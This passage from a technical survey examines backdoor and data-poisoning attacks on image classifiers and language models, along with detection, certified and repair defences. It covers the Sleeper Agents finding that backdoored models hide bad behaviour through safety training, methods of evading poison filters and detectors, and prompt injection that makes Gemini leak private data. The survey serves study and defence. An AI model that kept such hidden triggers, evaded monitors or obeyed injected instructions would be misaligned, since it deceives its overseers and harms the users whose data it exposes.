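where T adds the trigger and y is the correct label. The condition leaves out images that already belong to the target class, since the network would often give them that label anyway. Neither figure means much alone. A classifier that calls everything a bird has a success rate of 100% for the label "bird", but no user would accept it.

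Robust accuracy covers only changes within a budget, and a trigger such as a Post-it note is far outside an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. A network could therefore have high robust accuracy and still contain a backdoor. The attack success rate doesn't depend on the evaluator's skill, because the evaluator adds a known trigger to test images and counts how often the attack works. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't compute this rate.

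An evasion attacker has to hide, at most, the change to the input. A backdoor attacker may have to hide poisoned examples from people who check the data, the backdoor from people who test the model, and the trigger from people who see the input. What the attacker has to hide depends on the attack route and the setting. An outsourced trainer doesn't need to hide the poisoned examples, and someone facing an unattended camera doesn't need to hide the trigger.

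Attackers can use a faint trigger in the training data and a stronger one after training. Chen and colleagues blended purple sunglasses into 57 training pictures at 20% opacity. Test pictures edited to show people wearing the same glasses at full strength then fooled the model over 90% of the time. But 57 training pictures with large black-framed glasses gave only 7% success. Turner and colleagues changed the pixels in their corner patterns by only 16 of the 255 brightness steps during training. Whenever this faint trigger succeeded more than 20% of the time, the full-strength version almost always succeeded.

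### Is a trigger just another feature?

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor trigger from a naturally occurring feature. They pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats without changing the labels. A network trained on these pictures tended to classify other things as cats when they had hats on. But a dataset could easily contain many cats in hats without any attacker, and a network trained on it would learn the same association.

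An attacker may not have to change the training data at all. Adding antlers to CIFAR-10 pictures of other things makes models more likely to call them deer, and adding a tennis ball to ImageNet pictures can make a model answer "tennis ball". The tennis ball example is weaker, because the altered picture does show a tennis ball. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) gives stronger evidence. It reports small triggers that made one honestly trained network classify every cat picture tested as a bird.

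The argument is convincing about what the data alone can show, since pixels can't reveal whether someone meant a hat to be a trigger. But defenders often have other information. They may know who supplied each picture, or see that a picture labelled "bird" shows a truck. Khaddaj and colleagues would count these as assumptions too, but some of them are quite safe. The practical difficulty is false alarms. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) warns that a detector may mistake a natural weakness in a clean model for a backdoor.

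Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues propose one about how strongly the trigger affects the model. They treat a feature φ as anything an image either has or lacks. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with the feature when k training examples have it, where the output measures the correct label's lead. The feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the gain from one more example. They assume that the trigger is stronger than any other feature with the same number of examples, p. They compare the strengths at αp, where α is the share of the dataset that each test model trains on. If some other feature were stronger, they reason, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to prefer removing the weaker one.

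They tested this on CIFAR-10 with eight attacks, four with wrong labels and four with correct ones, that poisoned between 1.5% and 10% of the data. For each attack, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of the dataset and estimated how much the model's output on each image depended on the number of poisoned images. In seven of the eight cases, these estimates separated poisoned images from clean ones with scores of 97 to 99.9, where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance.

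In the eighth case, a wrong-label attack with 5% poison, the score was only 60.9. Half of the dataset already contained so many poisoned images that adding another made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. When the models were trained on 30% of the data instead, the score rose to 99.3. An effective trigger must be strong at some number of examples, but a defender may measure its strength at a different number.

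The scores are also a weaker test of the assumption than they seem, because Khaddaj and colleagues computed them knowing which images were poisoned. The scores show that poisoned images depend on other poisoned images, but they don't rule out a stronger natural feature. A search that didn't use this information is better evidence, and it scored between 74 and 96.

The assumption is likely to hold on CIFAR-10, where each of the ten classes has 5,000 training images. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, because one extra picture quickly improves accuracy on that breed. In a larger and less balanced dataset, a defender who removes the strongest features might delete the rare breeds and leave the trigger in place.

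## Which defences carry over to poisoning and backdoors?

Most defences against adversarial examples have a version for poisoning or backdoors, but each works only against attacks of a particular form. A defender can search a model for a trigger if the trigger is small, or train a model to resist poison if they can guess what the poison looks like. They can also prove that a few poisoned examples won't change a prediction, if they accept a less accurate model. Defenders can also inspect the training data or repair the finished model, which aren't options against evasion because the attacker hasn't tampered with either.

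### Searching for the trigger

A change that makes an honest model give almost every input the same label usually has to be much larger than a backdoor trigger. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), used this difference to detect backdoors. For each label t, their program looks for the smallest patch that makes the model return t for more than 99% of clean images. It solves

minimise ℓ(t, f((1 − m) · x + m · Δ)) + λ|m| over m and Δ,

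where ℓ is the loss, Δ is a pattern, and the mask m sets how far the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The size |m| is the sum of the mask values. The search resembles the one for a universal perturbation, but it aims at a single label and penalises the area covered.

The defender then checks whether any label has an unusually small patch. Each label's anomaly index is the distance of its patch size from the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median of those distances. If a patch is smaller than the median and its index is above 2, the defender takes this as a sign of a backdoor. Suppose a model's ten labels have patches of size 16, 70, 75, 78, 80, 82, 84, 86, 90 and 95. The median size is 81 and the median distance is 5.5, so the smallest patch has an index of 65/8.15, or about 8. If that patch's size were 68, its index would be about 1.6 and the defender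 would miss the backdoor.

All six backdoored models that Wang and colleagues tested scored above 3, while the clean versions all scored below 2. On traffic signs of 32 by 32 pixels, the method stopped working once the trigger grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the picture. It also failed when more than 8 of the 43 labels had backdoors, because small patches were no longer unusual. The search still found the right triggers, so a person who looked at the patches might have noticed them. If a trigger works only on inputs of one class, the defender has to search every pair of labels, which takes far more computation.

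*Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that the search can also get stuck before finding a patch trigger, or find an almost perfect "trigger" for a class nobody poisoned. One such pattern on CIFAR-10 looked like an aeroplane. Such false alarms follow from Khaddaj and colleagues' argument that a trigger can look like any other feature. In *BadEncoder* (2021), the attacker planted the backdoor in a pretrained feature extractor, and the classifiers built on it all scored below 2.

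### Does adversarial training stop backdoors?

One might expect adversarial training to make a network ignore triggers too. Weng, Lee and Wu, in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020), found the opposite. They put a small pattern in the corner of correctly labelled images of one class and compared networks trained on the poisoned data:

| Test set | Attack success after ordinary training | Attack success after adversarial training |
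|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 3.9% | 65.4% |

The poisoned images made up 5% of the training set, which on CIFAR-10 is half of the target class. When they made up only 1%, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 still rose from 15.2% to 88.9%. Training with interval bounds had a similar effect on digits, where the success rate rose from 36.3% to 92.4%.

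Weng and colleagues explain that an adversarially trained network relies less on faint patterns and more on conspicuous ones, such as a trigger that always appears with the target label. This can't be the whole explanation, because a trigger that only removed the blue from a few pixels also became more effective after adversarial training. NeurIPS (2020), which published the paper, questioned the general trade-off in its summary of the reviews and preferred the narrower claim that robust networks use different features and so learn triggers more readily when the labels are consistent with the images.

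Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, showed that the result depends on which changes the network trains against. On CIFAR-10 they found:

| Trigger | Changes used in training | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard patch | None | 94.8% | 100% |
| | ℓ∞ up to 12/255 | about 80% | 100% |
| | ℓ∞ up to 16/255 | about 70% | near 0% |
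| | Small shifts in pixel positions | 84.2% | 3.0% |
| Cartoon blended into the whole image | None | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| | ℓ∞ up to 4/255 | 87.2% | 4.6% |

A plausible explanation is that adversarial training removes a backdoor only when the attack used in training can disrupt the trigger. Changing each pixel by a few brightness steps can hide a faint overlay but hardly affects a black and white checkerboard, whereas moving the pixels distorts it. If the attack can't disrupt the trigger, the trigger becomes one of the few patterns the network can still rely on, which would explain Weng and colleagues' result.

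A defender who doesn't know the trigger can train against both kinds of change. Gao and colleagues did this and reduced the average success of seven attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.2% to 2.4%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by about 20 points and one attack still succeeded 22.9% of the time.

### Training against poison itself

A more direct approach is to use poison in the training loop instead of adversarial examples. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, did so as follows:

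1. Split each batch of training images at random into a part that will carry poison, usually about three-quarters, and a part that will serve as targets.
2. Pick a wrong label for the targets and run five steps of gradient matching on the images in the poison part.
3. Train the network on both parts with their original labels, so that it learns to classify the targets correctly despite the poison.

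The defender has an advantage because they can compute poison for the network's actual parameters at each training step, while an attacker has to prepare it on a surrogate model.

When the network was trained from scratch, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of trials without the defence and in none of 20 with it. Geiping and colleagues let the attacker prepare the poison on a network trained with the same defence, which makes this a fair adaptive test. However, zero successes in 20 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. In another experiment, where the user retrained only the last layer, the defence reduced the success of a feature-collision attack from 100% to 10%. It also reduced accuracy from 92.0% to 88.6% and increased the run time from 8 minutes to 40. Ordinary adversarial training at 8/255 reduced the attack's success to 5%, but it reduced accuracy to 77.8%.

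The defence was weaker against visible patches. Without it, an attack using a 4 by 4 patch of noise in 5% of the training images succeeded 69.9% of the time, and one using a small logo succeeded 79.7% of the time. Training with random noise patches reduced these rates to 29.8% and 66.1%, so the network had mainly learned to ignore noise. Training with patches cut from other photographs reduced both to about 26%. As with adversarial training against a single norm, the protection depended on how closely the training attack resembled the real one.

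### Voting across separate training sets

Certificates avoid this guesswork by covering every attack within a stated limit. But applying an existing input certificate directly to training data works badly. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, discuss an attempt to apply randomised smoothing to training images. On a set of 13,007 digits, the largest certificate from this attempt covered a total ℓ2 change of 2 across all the images.

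Levine and Feizi's own method instead assumes a limit on the number of poisoned examples, and the attacker may put anything in them. The defender assigns each training example to one of k groups by a fixed rule, such as the sum of its pixel values modulo k. The rule must depend only on the example, so that inserting one example can't move others to different groups. The defender trains a separate model on each group, and the models vote.

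Inserting or deleting one example changes one group, and so at most one vote. Suppose 1,000 models vote on a picture, 700 for "cat" and 300 for "dog". Each vote that moves from "cat" to "dog" reduces the lead of 400 by two, so 200 insertions or deletions could tie the vote at 500 each. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the label with the lower number, so the certificate covers 200 insertions or deletions if "cat" has the lower number and 199 if "dog" does. Altering an example counts as a deletion and an insertion, because the new version may belong to a different group, so the certificate covers only about 100 altered examples. Unlike randomised smoothing, the method involves no sampling error.

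The disadvantage is that each model sees very little data:

| Training set and number of models | Images per model | Accuracy without an attack | Insertions or deletions that at least half of test images withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1,200 models | 50 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits, 3,000 models | 20 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, 50 models | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, 250 models | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |
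| CIFAR-10, 1,000 models | 50 | 44.5% | None, as fewer than half are classified correctly |

On CIFAR-10, the best guarantee covers 9 examples, while Turner and colleagues needed about 75 for an effective backdoor. Accuracy is much better if the attacker can change only labels, because every model can then learn from all the images without using their labels. A defence that did this with 1,000 models kept 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and for at least half of the test images, its predictions were guaranteed against changes to 392 training labels. It gives no protection against clean-label poison, which changes the images.

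*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that voting also protects against backdoors if the trigger wouldn't work without poisoned data. The certificate guarantees only that the poison can't change the prediction on a triggered image, which may still be wrong.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantees by reusing each example in several models. The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) holds that if a learner needs n clean examples to get an input right, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. If this is true, partitioning and voting is already close to the best possible method, and larger guarantees will require models that learn from fewer examples.

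### Looking for poison in the data

A defender who has the training data can try to remove the poison. Poisoned examples may look ordinary to a person and still produce unusual activity inside a network, because the network recognises them by the trigger. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), Tran and others train a network on the suspect data and record the activity of one layer for each example with a given label. They find the direction v in which these records vary most and score example i by

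((rᵢ − r̄) · v)²,

where rᵢ is its record and r̄ is the average. They then remove the examples with the highest scores and train again.

This method works if the poison causes more variation than anything else. If a share p of the examples lies at a distance d from the rest, it adds p(1 − p)d² to the variance in that direction. Suppose d is 5 and the difference between birds in the sky and birds on the ground adds 1 to the variance in another direction. With 10% poison, the trigger adds 2.25, which is more than the backgrounds add. With 2%, it adds 0.49, and the method picks out unusual backgrounds instead.

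Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, also use the network's internal activity. Their method divides the examples with each label into two groups with similar activity, and the defender removes the group that looks suspicious. Weng and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10 and measured the share of removed images that were really poisoned:

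| Method | Poison and training | 5% of the data poisoned | 1% poisoned | 0.5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Wrong labels, ordinary training | 81.6% | 24.4% | 2.4% |
| | Correct labels, adversarial training | 50.1% | 10.6% | 5.2% |
| Activation clustering | Wrong labels, ordinary training | 100% | 100% | 5.6% |
| | Correct labels, adversarial training | 48.2% | 9.6% | 5.0% |

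For correctly labelled poison, neither method did noticeably better than chance. All of that poison was in one class of 5,000 images, so removing images from the class at random would give about 50%, 10% and 5%. The test also favoured the defender by revealing the target label for spectral signatures and the more heavily poisoned group for clustering. Weng and colleagues conclude that the methods don't suit adversarially trained networks, but they changed the labels and the training method together, so we can't tell from the comparison which change caused the failure.

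The filters can work very well in other settings. Geiping and colleagues found that when the user retrained only the last layer, both filters stopped the feature-collision attack in all 20 trials, with almost no loss of accuracy. That attack clusters many poisoned images around the target, which makes them easy to find. The filters also used the exact number of poisoned images, which a real defender wouldn't know.

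### Attackers who know the filter

These results come from attacks that weren't designed to avoid the filters. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), Koh and others designed poison to get past filters that remove unusual training examples. They placed the poisoned examples close together, so that each had near neighbours and looked less unusual, and constrained the attacker's optimisation so that the examples would pass the filter's test. With 3% poison, they raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24%, while the same defences stopped older attacks. Geiping and colleagues conclude more generally that an attacker can minimise any measure of abnormality that a filter uses.

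Qi and others (2023) did the same for filters that examine internal activity, in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. Their attacker also adds the trigger to some images but leaves those labels correct. The network then can't rely on the trigger alone to predict the target label and has to combine it with other features, so the poisoned images no longer form a separate group. To keep the attack effective, the attacker uses weaker or partial triggers in training and the full trigger afterwards. These attacks got past existing filters based on separation, which shows that backdoors often produce separation but don't have to.

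In 2021, Geiping and colleagues observed that researchers applied adaptive evaluation less rigorously to poisoning than to evasion. Practice still seems uneven in recent papers. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), an attack on pretrained image models, uses a version of Neural Cleanse with fixed settings that stops each search once the patch gives the target label an average confidence of 0.99. In the original, Wang and colleagues adjusted the penalty on patch size and continued until the search settled, using most of the steps to refine the patch. Stopping early may leave patches larger than necessary and hide the differences in patch size between labels. An attack that evades this version may still fail against the original detector, or against a defender who adapts the search to the attack.

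### Repairing a model

If a defender finds a likely trigger, they can train the model to ignore it. Wang and colleagues took a tenth of the clean training data for most of their models, added the recovered trigger to a fifth of those images without changing the labels, and trained for one pass. The original trigger's success rate fell from over 97% to at most 6.7%, and accuracy fell by at most 3.6 points. Training on clean images alone left the rate above 93% in the four models with BadNets-style backdoors, since those images don't contain the trigger.

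Removing the units that respond most strongly to the recovered trigger is quicker but less reliable. In one face-recognition model, Wang and colleagues removed 30% of the units in a layer. The recovered trigger then worked only 10.1% of the time, but the attacker's original trigger still worked 87.3%. A defender who tested the repair with only the recovered trigger would have thought the model was nearly safe.

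A defender who has neither the training data nor a recovered trigger can combine parts of two or more suspect models, as Li, Arora and colleagues (2025) do in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*. They reason that a backdoor depends on several parts working together, and that separately trained models rarely have backdoors in the same places. The defender runs a search program to decide which model supplies each part, then uses 20 to 50 clean examples per class to choose among the combinations.

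Li and colleagues proved that, for two-layer linear networks, swapping layers between models moves the output at least as far from the original models' outputs as averaging their weights does, when the result is averaged over the possible swaps. This is only indirect evidence that swapping removes backdoors, since a model can differ a lot from two backdoored models and still respond to a trigger. They also consider attackers who plant the same backdoor in several of the models, which partly tests the defence against adaptive attacks. The plan for swapping parts depends only on the network's design, so a stronger attacker would work out the likely swaps and train a backdoor to survive them.

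### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors can't solve the problem in general. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will reveal.

One construction uses digital signatures. Only someone with a secret key can feasibly produce a valid signature for any message, but anyone can check it with a public key. The trainer adds a check to an honest classifier that reads part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model returns the trainer's chosen label, and otherwise it returns the honest classifier's answer. To use the backdoor, the trainer slightly changes an input so that it contains a valid signature.

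A tester who can only query the backdoored model would have to forge a digital signature to find an input on which its output differs from that of the model without the backdoor. Even someone who has seen many triggered inputs can't make a new one. These guarantees assume only that secure signatures exist, which is true if one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist.

Someone who can read the model's code might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and others therefore give another construction for a simpler kind of model, in which the trainer draws the first layer at random and learns only the last. A dishonest trainer draws the random numbers from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret direction, and moving an input along that direction changes the label. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving the continuous learning with errors problem,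 which cryptographers believe is hard because it is related to hard lattice problems. The result covers only particular kinds of model, not every deep network.

A model backdoored with the signature construction can also be seen as having adversarial examples that no efficient attacker can find, so it could pass any adaptive test. Certificates don't solve this either. A correct verifier can't certify a backdoored model within a radius that includes the trigger, so if it could efficiently certify honest models of the same kind, it would distinguish them from the backdoored ones, which the second construction rules out.

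### Removal without detection

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2024) showed that a defender may be able to remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. The method uses the structure of the correct answers rather than that of the model.

Suppose inputs are strings of ones and zeros, and the task is to determine whether certain positions contain an odd number of ones. A model gets 1% of all possible inputs wrong, including every input with the trigger. To classify an input x, the defender draws a random string r and makes a second string by flipping the bits of x wherever r has a one. The defender queries the model on r and the second string, then answers "odd" if the two results differ and "even" if they match. This answer is correct whenever both results are correct. Each string on its own is completely random, whatever x contains, so the chance that the model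 gets either one wrong is at most 2%. The defender can repeat this with new random strings and take a majority vote. The trigger no longer helps the attacker because the model never receives x itself.

The proofs cover tasks where the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to a function dominated by a few simple patterns like the one above. Nobody knows of such a function for recognising a cat, so the method doesn't yet apply to ordinary image classifiers. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) describes a similar division in other theoretical work. Defences exist for model families with limited flexibility (bounded VC dimension), but researchers have constructed families for which defence is computationally infeasible.

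### Backdoors that survive safety training

Developers often train a model further after obtaining it, but this does not reliably remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and others trained language models to behave badly only when a trigger appeared, then applied standard safety training. The backdoors often survived, especially in the largest models. Training the models on prompts that provoked the bad behaviour could make them better at recognising the real trigger, so they behaved well on the test prompts but kept the backdoor. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that further training on clean images did little to remove a backdoor from an image network.

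Later results have been more mixed. Price and others (2024), in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, found that safety training worked well against backdoors triggered by news from after the model's training period, but less well against those triggered by simple phrases. The backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* survived further training, though it usually failed to work.

Detection has also had some success. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (Anthropic, 2024) reported that a linear classifier reading the internal activity of the *Sleeper Agents* models could predict very accurately when one was about to misbehave. The researchers cautioned that the signal might be a result of how they had planted the backdoors. They also had not tested the classifier against an attacker who trained the model to hide the signal, as Qi and others did with filters for poisoned images.

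## Do these threat models fit language models?

Most of the threat models described so far come from work on classifiers. A large language model can write any text in reply to any text, so an attacker's goals and permitted actions are harder to specify. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that this has made the field's problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. Two of the paper's four authors, Carlini and Tramèr, had earlier broken many defences for image classifiers. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, but much of the evidence it cites dates from 2024 or earlier.

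The two most relevant attacks on language models here are jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user gets a chat model to produce something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document or email that the model will read while doing a task for someone else. Both are evasion attacks, and their inputs are adversarial examples under the broad definition.

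### An image classifier and a chat model

| Element | Image classifier in a standard test | Chat model facing a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A wrong label | An output the developer forbids, often described only as "harmful" |
| Knowledge | Usually the full model | For leading closed models, usually only the answers, from a system that may change without notice |
| Capability | Changing each pixel by at most 8/255 | Submitting any text, over any number of turns, and sometimes altering the model too |
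| Measure of success | Share of test images misclassified | A person's or another model's judgement of each answer |
| Measure of what a defence costs | Accuracy on unaltered images | Usefulness across an open-ended range of tasks |

The attacker's goal is the vaguest of these. A classifier's answer either matches the correct label or doesn't. But suppose a chat model answers a request for dangerous information with confident but useless instructions. One evaluator may count this as harmful because the model tried to comply, and another as harmless because nobody could use the result. Rando and colleagues note that even people struggle to judge such answers unless they are experts. Some forbidden outputs are also uninteresting because they give the user nothing new, such as when a model repeats a harmful passage the user supplied.

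Researchers also study more capable attackers, who can alter a language model's parameters. This capability is rarely considered for image classifiers, because an attacker who could retrain one could just ruin its accuracy. It matters for language models because someone who wants dangerous knowledge from a model may not care whether its other abilities suffer.

### Why images had a bound

A classifier's right answer depends on its input. If an attacker replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, "dog" is correct and the attacker has achieved nothing. Researchers therefore needed a rule for which changes leave the right answer alone, and a norm gave them a cheap one. The attacker looks for an image x′ with

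f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where x is the original image and y its label.

Some outputs of a chat model should never appear, whatever the user types. If H is the set of forbidden outputs, the attacker looks for any text x′ with

f(x′) ∈ H.

This condition doesn't refer to an original input, so there is no distance to measure. Robust accuracy and certificates therefore don't apply, because robust accuracy is defined for a distance budget and a certificate covers a set of changes around one input. Researchers also can't remove the budget to check whether accuracy falls to zero.

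A researcher could still limit the attacker to, say, 20 added tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible additions, and a real attacker would have no reason to stop at 20.

The contrast is less clear for prompt injection, because the correct action does depend on the input. Forwarding an email is right if the user asked for it and wrong if only a stranger asked for it in a message. But the stranger's message can take any form, so this dependence doesn't give a natural bound on the attack either.

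### Searching for attacks on text

An attacker can brighten one pixel of an image slightly and see whether the loss rises. In text, the attacker has to replace a whole token, and the gradient is a poor guide to the effect. Harmfulness also has no formula, so automated attacks maximise a stand-in for it, and an input that scores well on the stand-in may not produce anything harmful. Rando and colleagues describe this kind of search as close to random. Programs easily outperformed people at attacking images, but the paper reports that people writing attacks by hand still find worse failures in language models than programs do.

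Weak search also makes defence harder, because adversarial training depends on a strong attack. Developers of language models mostly train against known attacks or add separate filters. Dalvi and colleagues' spam filter was likewise trained against the spammer's strategy from the previous round. Some developers instead perturb the network's internal activations, which can be changed in small steps. Rando and colleagues point out that none of these methods produces a model whose security anyone can analyse formally.

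However, their claim about search is too broad for attacks with an exact goal. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether automated attacks could make Google's Gemini send private information, such as a passport number, to an attacker. A program could check whether each attempt had worked, and in two scenarios, three attacks on Gemini 2.0 succeeded between 66% and 100% of the time. The attacks needed between 540 and about 125,000 queries, and the researchers ran them on the model alone, without the other safeguards in Google's products.

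### Models as judges

When success is harder to check, evaluators usually use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues list several problems with these judges. Some count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, and attackers can fool them. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge may get a nearly perfect score while missing every harmful answer the judge misses.

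*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated judges with people. The researchers attacked four open models, used one automated judge to pick out answers that seemed harmful, and had people rate 6,642 of them. People rated only 1,437 (22%) as harmful, even though an answer counted as harmful if the model partly complied, whether or not its instructions would work. (The paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round.) On a balanced selection of these answers, four other judges did only slightly better than guessing. Combining them didn't solve the problem, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

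These figures understate how well judges perform in everyday use, because the sample left out every answer the first judge had labelled safe, including plain refusals that any judge would recognise. That omission also makes it impossible to tell how many harmful answers the first judge missed. The false alarms still matter, because reported success rates depend on the answers that judges flag.

A judge's errors matter most when an attack makes many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a single attempt has a 1% chance of a false success. Over 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one false success is over 99%, even if the model never produces anything harmful. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction for false alarms.

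A defence's side effects are also hard to measure. A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, and no fixed test covers everything people use a chat model for. If the developer changes a closed model without announcing it, a second team can't tell whether a different result comes from a better attack or a change to the model.

### Poisoning and backdoors

In BadNets, the attacker wanted a network to classify a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed-limit sign, and it was easy to count how often it did. A backdoor in a language model may be meant to spread misinformation, which is much harder to specify and count. Rando and colleagues add that such goals conflict with the developer's. Developers train chat models against harmful answers, whether or not a backdoor caused them, but they have no reason to train a sign classifier against answering "speed limit", which is correct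 for some signs.

Developers first train a language model on a huge collection of text, then fine-tune it on smaller, more carefully chosen datasets to make it a helpful assistant. An attacker may be able to reach only one of these stages, and later training can overwrite the poison, though the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* often survived it. A threat model therefore has to specify which stage the attacker can reach, and a test has to measure the effect on the finished assistant.

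The poisoning budget is also harder to define for language models. It usually counts training examples, but web text doesn't divide neatly into examples. One altered article may appear in many copies and extracts, and developers seldom publish exactly what data they trained on. A guarantee against 200 inserted examples, such as one obtained by voting among models trained on separate data, is less useful if nobody knows how many examples one edit creates.

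Cost is perhaps the most serious obstacle, because showing that poison caused a behaviour requires a second model trained the same way on clean data. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 CIFAR-10 models for each attack they studied, but a single training run for a large language model can cost millions of dollars. Souly and colleagues avoided much of this cost by using smaller models. Their results were also easy to score because their backdoor produced gibberish, whereas subtle misinformation would be much harder to score.

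### Objectives that a program can check

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that earlier robustness research made little measurable progress because people pursued better scores without rigorous, standardised tests, and that work on language models may repeat the mistake. They propose dividing the problem into parts that researchers can measure, reproduce and compare, and running more experiments with outcomes that are easy to measure. For example, an attacker might have to make the model produce a slur or reveal a hidden key. A program can check for either by matching text, without a judge.

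A model that protects a secret key may still give dangerous instructions, so passing such a test would prove little about harm in general, just as resistance to small perturbations proves little about other attacks. Failure would be more informative. Rando and colleagues, who also favour narrow, formal problems, say that researchers who can't solve such problems have little hope of solving vaguer ones.

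Shi and colleagues' test of Gemini is similar to the hidden-key example but has a practical use. In their threat model, the attacker wants private information and controls some of the data Gemini retrieves, but not the user's request. The attacker may know roughly what the user will ask, but doesn't know the private information. The attacker sees the model's outputs and, in some cases, some information about its probabilities.

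The test also shows that an exact measure isn't enough if the attacks are out of date. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of successful attacks paired with safe responses. On a fixed set of 1,799 prompts optimised against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. Shi and colleagues then ran the attacks afresh against the new model:

| Scenario | Average of three attacks, Gemini 2.0 | Average, Gemini 2.5 | Best attack, Gemini 2.0 | Best attack, Gemini 2.5 |
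|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, included in the training | 80.3% | 32.9% | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Calendar, left out of the training | 98.5% | 51.4% | 100% | 94.6% |

They acknowledge that they would have overestimated the model's robustness without these adaptive tests. The averages still overstate its robustness, because a real attacker can use whichever attack works best. In the calendar scenario, the training hardly affected the most effective attack.

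Shi and colleagues also report that, unlike adversarial training on images, the training didn't noticeably reduce Gemini's general abilities. Part of their evidence is that Gemini 2.5 matched other top models on a public leaderboard. A comparison with the same model trained without the attack examples would be more convincing.

Google's adaptive testing follows the rules that Carlini, Tramèr and others drew up for image classifiers, but many developers of defences haven't adopted them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and others, 2025) reports that twelve published defences for language models failed against attackers who adapted to them. It calls the evaluation of such defences "strictly worse" than it was in adversarial machine learning a decade earlier. That seems too harsh, since Tramèr and colleagues found that even in 2017 developers tested almost no image defences adaptively.

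### Objections to the pessimistic view

One of the objections Rando and colleagues discuss is that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved on from toy problems to real ones. Researchers could have set an artificial bound for attackers of chat models too, but chose to study attackers without one, much as Gilmer and colleagues had urged. Rando and colleagues agree that demonstrating a real vulnerability can be valuable even if nobody can define the harm precisely. They ask researchers to state in each paper whether the aim is to demonstrate a vulnerability or to advance scientific understanding, which they think requires well-defined problems. The distinction is useful, but the Gemini test suggests that one experiment can sometimes do both.

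Another objection is that jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than adversarial examples. A classifier has to recognise guacamole without ever calling a cat guacamole, whereas a chat model should never explain how to build a bomb in any context. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, including answers that are harmless separately but not together, so it is hard even to define what the model should never say. Some developers try to block forbidden answers by checking the model's internal activity for warning signs. Detectors of adversarial images relied on similar signs, and attackers who knew about the detectors evaded most of them.

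A more practical objection is that several safeguards together may be good enough even if no single one is. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers increasingly combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring. In the Gemini calendar scenario, adding a warning not to reveal private information reduced the best attack's success rate from 94.6% to 6.2%. The warning had already limited the same attack to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so it accounted for most of the improvement. Shi and colleagues caution that it may work less well against attacks that involve several steps.

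Some safeguards restrict which actions a model can take instead of relying on it to recognise an attack, so a hijacked model may still be unable to send an email for the attacker. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an attack success rate below 5% against one such defence in an adaptive test. This result is encouraging but preliminary, because the sample size was three and stronger attacks remain untested.

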